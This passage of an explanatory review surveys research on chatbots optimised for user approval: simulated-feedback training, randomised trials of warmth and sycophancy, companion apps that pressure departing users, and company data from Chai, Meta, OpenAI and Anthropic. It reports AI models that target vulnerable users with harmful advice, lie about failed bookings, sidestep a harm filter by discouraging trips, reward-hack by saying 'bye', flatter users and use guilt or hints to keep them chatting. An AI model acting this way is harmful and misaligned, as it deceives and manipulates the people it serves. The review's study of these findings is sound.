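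The mathematics cannot distinguish therapy from manipulation, because the same numbers can describe either. Suppose Bob's scores came instead from a man who hates his first run and loves running a month later. Most people would approve of that influence, especially if he had asked for help getting fit. Therapists and teachers routinely change what people want, and a rule against all such change would forbid their work. The earlier working definition of therapy depends on facts that the ratings don't record.

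### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The best-known test of these ideas is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the updated model.

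They used four settings:

- In **therapy conversations**, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent impulses, and liked replies that encouraged them to carry on.
- In **booking assistance**, users wanted a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed. They could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In **advice on risky actions**, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could improve their later ratings.
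- In **political questions**, users revealed their own views and liked agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and gave one gambling pharmacist tips on stealing medication without getting caught. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The adviser left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action. The political chatbot came to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

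A therapy service whose clients all reward bad advice is unrealistic, so in the next experiment most simulated users were sensible and disliked harmful encouragement. Only the vulnerable users rewarded it. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving well with almost everyone else.

In one comparison, a restaurant owner called Pedro, who has been off methamphetamine for three days, asks a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users whether a small hit would get him through the week at work. The chatbot tells him to take the drug when its notes describe him as overly dependent on its guidance. When they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praises his three clean days and suggests alternatives. Asked to write out its reasons before replying to Pedro when he was described as dependent, the model included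 the aim "to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, it justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

The formula helps to explain why the sensible majority gave so little protection. Training adjusts the probabilities of replies separately for each kind of prompt, so if the model can tell two groups apart, one group's disapproval need not affect the replies the other group gets. In the main experiment the model could do this easily, because its notes more or less identified the gullible users. But it didn't need such explicit notes. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and sensible users, the notes differed only in whether a user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target users with the colour that marked the vulnerable group. In another, both groups opened with identical messages,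 so the model had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. First, they mixed existing safety-training data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material.

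The other used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model being trained could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through.

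The most troubling result came from the booking assistant. With the filter in place, it stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though it had information showing that the tool had failed and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception. Users who are talked out of a trip may never find out why the assistant discouraged them, whereas they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

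Standard tests also missed much of the change because they contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The trained models scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users in training were vulnerable. Adding safety data could even improve the scores while the harmful behaviour continued. To find this behaviour, someone would have to check conversations like those used in training, which outsiders rarely have.

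### What simulated users leave out

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge without anyone intending it, but not how often it does. The main model was small even for 2024. The researchers found similar behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but today's leading assistants are far more capable and are trained in much more elaborate ways. The researchers also built the simulated users to be exploitable, whereas real therapy clients may value a hard truth, and real booking tools usually work. Williams and colleagues reply that a few exploitable users are enough for the targeting to emerge. That is a fair answer as long as those users rate harmful replies highly and leave clues that a model can pick up.

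The simulated users didn't form habits either. Each therapy conversation had only one reply, and attempts to train on exchanges of up to ten turns were too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The results are therefore about how an assistant changes in response to users' approval, and leave open whether its approval gradually changes users.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They asked 530 people in 52 countries to talk to four models and judge them, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in much the same order as the real people did. But they predicted individuals' choices poorly, raised different topics, varied less than real people, and were more easily swayed by a reply's position on the screen. Simulations may therefore be a reasonable guide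 to the direction of a training method's effect, but not to how many people it would affect. Two of the models had learned from real people's ratings, which had made them more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) applied a similar method to messages written for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose one message from each pair, and the models were trained on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

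The trained models usually won more often, and most kinds of harmful content became more common. The largest increase was in social media posts by one model, Qwen, where disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Some of the errors were small, such as changing "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although that model, Llama, produced more of it in election statements. Training a model to compete for approval does not always make it less truthful, and the effect may depend on how the model behaved before training.

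The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in misleading claims, come from different training methods, though its abstract presents them together. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misleading claims by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The gain in appeal was therefore not limited to the simulated audience. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and they never found out whether the product matched its description.

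### Rating the outcome instead of the reply

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for users' well-being, attributes sycophancy partly to evaluations that measure only short-term effects. One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this with a shopping assistant that could see the details of three products while the customer could not. A simulated customer asked questions, decided what to buy and rated the service. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings given straight after the decision. For the other, the customer gave a rating only after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacked the 8K screen they needed.

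With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' results got worse, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Delayed ratings removed most of the benefit of these claims. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate, as long as it is independent of what the assistant told the customer, because the assistant then gains nothing by misleading the customer.

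They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. At first, the average rating was 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After the participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. A company that looked only at the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant.

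Shopping suits this method because whether a television has an 8K screen is a simple fact, and a model needs only seconds to simulate the customer finding out. It is much harder to simulate whether six months of nightly reassurance left an anxious man better or worse off. Delayed ratings also correct only for users who misjudge the future, not for users whose preferences the assistant has changed. Alice, for example, would rate her assistant highly a year later if she was by then happy eating junk food.

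## Randomised trials in which people talked to chatbots

Liang and colleagues' shoppers used their assistant only once. Other teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed some of them for up to a month. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the chatbot is the most likely cause of any later difference. A reinforcer is defined by its effect on behaviour, so it matters what each trial measured, and most recorded what people felt or planned to do.

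### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth in steps

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults. The trials varied how far a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship. The versions ranged from a formal, impersonal chatbot to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, revealed more about itself over time and showed an interest in the user.

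The obvious way to vary this is to give the model written instructions, but users can talk a model out of those. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal workings instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them step by step. The researchers looked for one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, that would push the activations towards relationship-seeking replies. They had language models write thousands of conversations with two alternative replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted the vector until adding it at one layer made the first kind of reply more probable and subtracting it made the second kind more probable. The rest of the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, stayed the same. During a conversation the calculation is simple:

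new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The trials used five doses, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest). In a preliminary study, 297 people noticed the differences between doses and found the replies about equally coherent at each. When simulated users asked the steered model to act more like a friend or more like a tool, its manner shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points.

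The method doesn't completely isolate warmth. As the dose rose from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used, the model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably also got a more sycophantic one.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either could or could not draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

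### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the pull to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, may feel drawn to a machine he no longer enjoys playing.

After every conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, a month later, the gap was 4 points. It narrowed because people gradually found the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, by about the same amount. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. A company that collected ratings only in the first session would therefore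 have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the relationship-seeking models after a month.

The main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether people felt sad that their conversations were over for the week. Sadness was about 6 points higher out of 100 with the relationship-seeking models. It rose in all groups, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking models also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with these models had no such effect a month later.

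Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged. The fall in liking is clear, and so is the gap in sadness between the groups. The evidence that sadness grew faster with the warm models is much weaker, because the difference in trend was small and only just statistically significant. A single question about sadness is also only a rough measure of wanting, since people can be sorry that a holiday has ended without feeling any urge to book another.

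The researchers also looked at each person's trends. Liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it both rose in 45% of people. In another 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one. The figure was one in 11 when they compared personal conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the main analysis considered only the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough.

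People felt somewhat better straight after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month. The warm models had no detectable effect on scores from standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

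None of these results measures reinforcement. Participants were paid by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so their coming back every day is little evidence that they wanted to. In the one test of behaviour, at the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to their chatbot. About 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as among people who had used a chatbot only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm model than to a cold one, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest model, perhaps out of politeness. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for each of the other models.

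### More warmth is not always more appealing

People found the moderately warm model (dose +0.5) the most engaging, felt most attached to it and were most inclined to seek AI companionship after using it. The +1 model appealed to them less. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human, and suggest that a model's displays of emotion and claims to have lived a life can put people off.

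A company that tuned its chatbot for popularity would therefore stop well short of making it gush, and companies may already have been close to that point. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores for relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of roughly +0.3.

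Memory made little difference, although people noticed it. When asked whether their chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it did not affect wellbeing, but it did make people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. Much of the feeling of being known may come from warmth, since people found the relationship-seeking models more personalised even when those models had no memory. The trial gives little support to the idea that memory helps keep people hooked, as some accounts of chatbot addiction suggest, at least over a month and with a memory made of summaries.

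### When the chatbot takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people are affected when a chatbot tells them they are right. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that disapproved.

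On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot sided with them felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined dilemma. Sycophantic replies, which took the reader's side, had even larger effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. A friendly tone didn't change either outcome. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't either, although it made them trust the reply less. A label saying "written by AI" would therefore do little to protect users from flattery.

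Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who had received the disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic ones. Writing a letter for a researcher takes more commitment than ticking a box, but it is not the same as apologising to a friend. The greater willingness to return was also only an intention, as the researchers did not track who came back.

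Another difficulty is that one chatbot approved and the other disapproved, so the difference in their effects could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral replies as implied approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or see that person's point of view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result suggests that some of the effect they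 found came from their disapproving chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so this trial tests the effect of agreement more cleanly than the steering experiment. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those who had the sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, relative to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

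Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their data, people in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrow gap statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study randomised only which chatbot people used, not how well understood they felt. For example, someone who has had a bad week with friends might rate both their social life and their friends' understanding poorly.

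The two long trials had opposite results on one measure, how well people felt their chatbot understood them. In the steering experiment, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with warm models. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, they felt increasingly understood, most of all by the sycophantic chatbot. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than claims of friendship do. But the trials also differed in country, model and choice of topics, and no one has directly compared the two styles.

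Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Unlike Newman and colleagues with their two teenagers, the researchers did not test whether what people picked worked as a reinforcer, so the result shows only a preference.

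### Trials that found no effect, or a good one

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked. Neither the way people communicated with the chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

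People could use the chatbot as much as they wanted, and those who used it more had worse results on all four measures, whichever version they had. Heavy use may not have caused the worse results, because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone who is already lonely has more reason to talk to one every evening. OpenAI's own account of the trial describes these links as correlations, not as evidence of cause. It also reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users, but this finding is no longer in the revised version of the paper.

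Unlike participants in the steering experiment, those in Fang and colleagues' trial could decide for themselves how long to talk. The researchers could have made the amount of use their main outcome and tested whether an engaging voice brought people back more often than a neutral one. Instead, their four main outcomes were questionnaire measures, and they treated use as a predictor. The trial is therefore good evidence that these particular design choices did little to people's wellbeing in a month, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement.

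In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with so few people, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies. Among Replika's users, those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and people who craved company were more likely to see it that way. This might help identify who is most open to influence, but it is another correlation.

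Guingrich and Graziano also planned to check how much each group was still using its app or games four weeks after the daily task ended. They predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. Use would be voluntary by then, as a test of reinforcement requires. But Replika differs from a word game in many ways, and we couldn't tell from a difference in later use which of them was responsible.

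*Effectiveness of a fully automated mobile therapeutic versus a general chatbot* reports a three-week trial with 147 people in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell both in a group using a purpose-built therapy chatbot and in one using ChatGPT. Most participants skipped some of their sessions, which may suggest that they wanted the chatbots less than critics fear.

### Chatbots that object when users leave

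The clearest effects on behaviour come from the last moments of a conversation. In 2025, researchers tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

In the five ordinary companion apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, or implied that they would suffer if left alone. Others hinted at something interesting still to come, and a few acted out grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never used such pressure, so companion chatbots don't inevitably behave this way.

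To see whether the pressure worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a specially built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the reply each participant got. Participants could leave by clicking a button, and they did not know that they would be paid for any extra time.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
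|---|---|---|
| Plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint of "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The most effective reply produced about 16 times as many messages as a plain goodbye, but hardly anyone sends a message after a plain goodbye, and even the longest average stay was under two minutes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a relationship having had time to develop.

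Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase, even when the chatbot had tried to make people feel guilty. Curiosity explained only a small part of the effect of the hint, about seven seconds and 0.3 messages in the further experiment. Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were still polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have included all of these, even those telling the chatbot to let the person go.

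In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Guilt and physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint did not, even though people considered it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. It was also the tactic that kept people chatting longest, so a company watching its cancellations would have little reason to remove it.

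These experiments are stronger than the other trials because they measured real behaviour and randomised its cause, but they don't demonstrate reinforcement. "One more thing" works as a prompt, getting an immediate response much as a ringing phone does. Reinforcement would change what users do in later conversations. If a user stays longer and the pleading stops, the relief could make staying more likely next time, which would be negative reinforcement. But the pleading could also punish saying goodbye and teach people to close the app without a word. In the three apps for which the researchers had data, only about a quarter of users announced that they were leaving, so most users may already do this.

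### A trial that could detect reinforcement

A direct test would need people who use a chatbot for their own reasons and are not paid to open it. Researchers would count a particular behaviour, such as asking again for reassurance about a worry the chatbot has already addressed. In one group, the chatbot would answer each such request with warmth and comfort. Each person in a second group would be paired with someone in the first and receive just as much comfort, but at moments unrelated to what they had asked. The chatbot would be equally accurate and helpful in both groups.

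The second group matters most, and none of the trials had one like it. If requests for reassurance rose only in the first group, the comfort would be acting as a reinforcer. If they rose equally in both, the comfort would only be making the chatbot nicer to use, so that people brought it more of everything. The researchers could check for this by adding a third group that got no extra comfort. After two or three months, they could stop the comforting replies for half of the first group and see whether the requests declined, as Verplanck did when his students stopped agreeing with their friends.

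An ethics committee might well object to a trial that tries to make anxious people more dependent on reassurance, but researchers could test the same mechanism with a harmless habit. For example, a chatbot could praise participants for attempting a sentence in a foreign language, and the researchers could tell them from the start which habit it was meant to build.

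## Company data, surveys and case reports from real use

Most of the randomised trials paid people to open a chatbot, so participants' return visits were weak evidence of what they wanted. Companies have millions of users who come back for their own reasons, and can give different users different versions of a chatbot and count who returns. A few companies have published their results.

### Choosing the replies that keep people talking

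Chai is a companion app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company began selecting replies for engagement. The company started with a small language model tuned on novels, because tuning on ordinary dialogue had made the model bland. It then trained a reward model on the app's records to predict what a user would do after a given reply. One version predicted whether the user would write again, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen.

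The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that scored highest. Chai did not train the chatbot on these scores. It gave each version to a separate group of new users, gave another group the chatbot without selection, and followed all the groups for 30 days. The table shows the gains over the chatbot without selection.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
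|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. The chatbots that hinted at "one more thing" also suggest that a reply can prompt another message without making the app worth reopening. A company could therefore end up with a different chatbot if it optimised for conversation length rather than return visits.

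This is close to a real test of reinforcement. Nobody paid the users, the company varied what they got for opening the app, and the better-rewarded groups opened it more over a month. But the experiment doesn't identify what rewarded them. Selection may simply have removed clumsy replies from a weak chatbot, and people use most products more when they work better. Even an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. Irvine and colleagues also give only relative gains, so the 30% could mean 13 users in 100 instead of 10, or 1.3 instead of 1. They released the paper as an unfinished draft, with "X" in place of some of the numbers.

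Star ratings were less useful to Chai than users' behaviour. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, so there was little to learn from them. Selecting replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while selecting for four stars had no clear effect. Avoiding replies that users disliked apparently helped more than looking for ones they loved.

### Training for hearts

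Meta trained its assistant on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a "love" reaction. Meta's researchers used this signal, alongside helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a Llama model. The love signal had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third, while helpfulness always had 0.7 and safety 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the three versions.

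They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with return visits. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The replies may not have caused the return visits, because people who like an app from the start are likely both to click hearts and to return.

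Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The lower weight raised that rate by 9.7%, and the higher weight raised it by 28%, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The 9.7% gain was barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can leave many hearts, so chance could plausibly explain that gain.

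Rewarding the assistant for hearts lowered its helpfulness scores by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and lowered its safety scores too. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model tended to give refusals low scores even when the assistant was right to refuse. Meta's researchers relied on the separate safety signal to counteract this.

The most heavily trained version also said "bye" more often, with the share of replies containing the word rising from 0.7% to 2.8%. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often left one as they signed off. When a user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye repeatedly. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the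 untrained one.

Meta's researchers chose hearts as a stand-in for lasting satisfaction, but they reported no effect of the training on return visits. Their experiment is good evidence that users' approval can change an assistant in a live product, but it doesn't show whether the more cheerful assistant then affected its users.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of approval training going wrong. OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

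OpenAI attributes the problem to a combination of changes, so the episode is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings produce flattery than people often claim. The update combined the new thumbs signal with changes to memory and more recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish a comparison between versions with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. The company still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That fits Chai's experience with low star ratings.

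Accounts of the decision to release the update also differ. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it says that even the expert testers who had doubts never explicitly flagged the problem. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that a version called "HH" was too sycophantic, but managers released it because users in the trial group came back more often.

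In both accounts, favourable figures from users outweighed the staff's doubts. The accounts differ on how specific those doubts were, and on whether the deciding figure was approval or return visits. The second difference matters more here because, if the newspaper is right, OpenAI chose the model partly on the basis of engagement. That is compatible with the company's practice of looking at patterns of use before a launch.

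The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI released no data on whether users' habits changed, so the episode provides almost no evidence about reinforcement. It does provide strong evidence about how a company can misread users' approval.

### Conversations that users like and may regret

Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, has published more about what its users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges with the potential to weaken people's own judgement in any of three ways:

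- **Beliefs:** the assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that neighbours and the police are working together against them.
- **Values:** the user might let the assistant decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the assistant might write every message in a courtship, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient measure on a four-level scale, because it accepts a grade of mild where a human chose moderate.

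Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have some 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

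Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because a case could be detected only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned what had happened.

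Conversations about false beliefs often escalated. The user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user then made larger claims based on it. This resembles how Verplanck's students drew opinions out of their roommates by agreeing with them. But a person with a delusion might also escalate in front of a silent listener. The researchers also could not follow users across conversations.

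They then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so kinder ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Asking for ratings later, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers, would catch advice that users came to regret but could easily miss false beliefs, because users who still hold one have no reason to mark the conversation down.

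A company that trained directly on these clicks would reward the riskier conversations. Anthropic's own training signal doesn't seem to do this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite answers that take over the user's judgement, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer. The share of answers that took over the user's judgement barely changed, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users apparently did, nor penalised them.

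Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, especially from about June. New Claude models came out shortly before then, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### Likes and the timing of posts

Identifying a habit requires records of what people do over weeks and months, because a click records approval at only one moment. Social media provides good records, since every post has a date and a count of likes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. If likes reinforce posting, people should post again sooner when they have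 been getting many likes.

They began with a curve from animal research called the quantitative law of effect:

B = k × r ÷ (r + r₀)

Here B is the rate of responding, r is the rate of reward, k is the individual's maximum rate of responding, and r₀ is the rate of reward that produces half of that maximum. Someone whose k is 10 posts a month and whose r₀ is 50 likes a month would post 5 times a month at 50 likes, 6.7 times at 100 and 8 times at 200, so the second doubling of likes adds fewer posts than the first. The curve fitted the data from all four sites better than a straight line did, but part of that fit may arise simply because people who post more also collect more likes.

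A stricter test took people's past waiting times between posts into account. On all four sites, their past likes still helped to predict how long they would wait before the next post. Lindström and colleagues also built a model in which people weigh the effort of posting against the likes they miss by waiting. It described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which everyone posts at their own steady pace.

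Likes can predict posting without causing it. Someone on a good holiday takes better photographs, gets more likes and posts more often, whether or not the likes matter to them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the likes that 176 people received on an imitation social media site. More frequent likes made people post again sooner.

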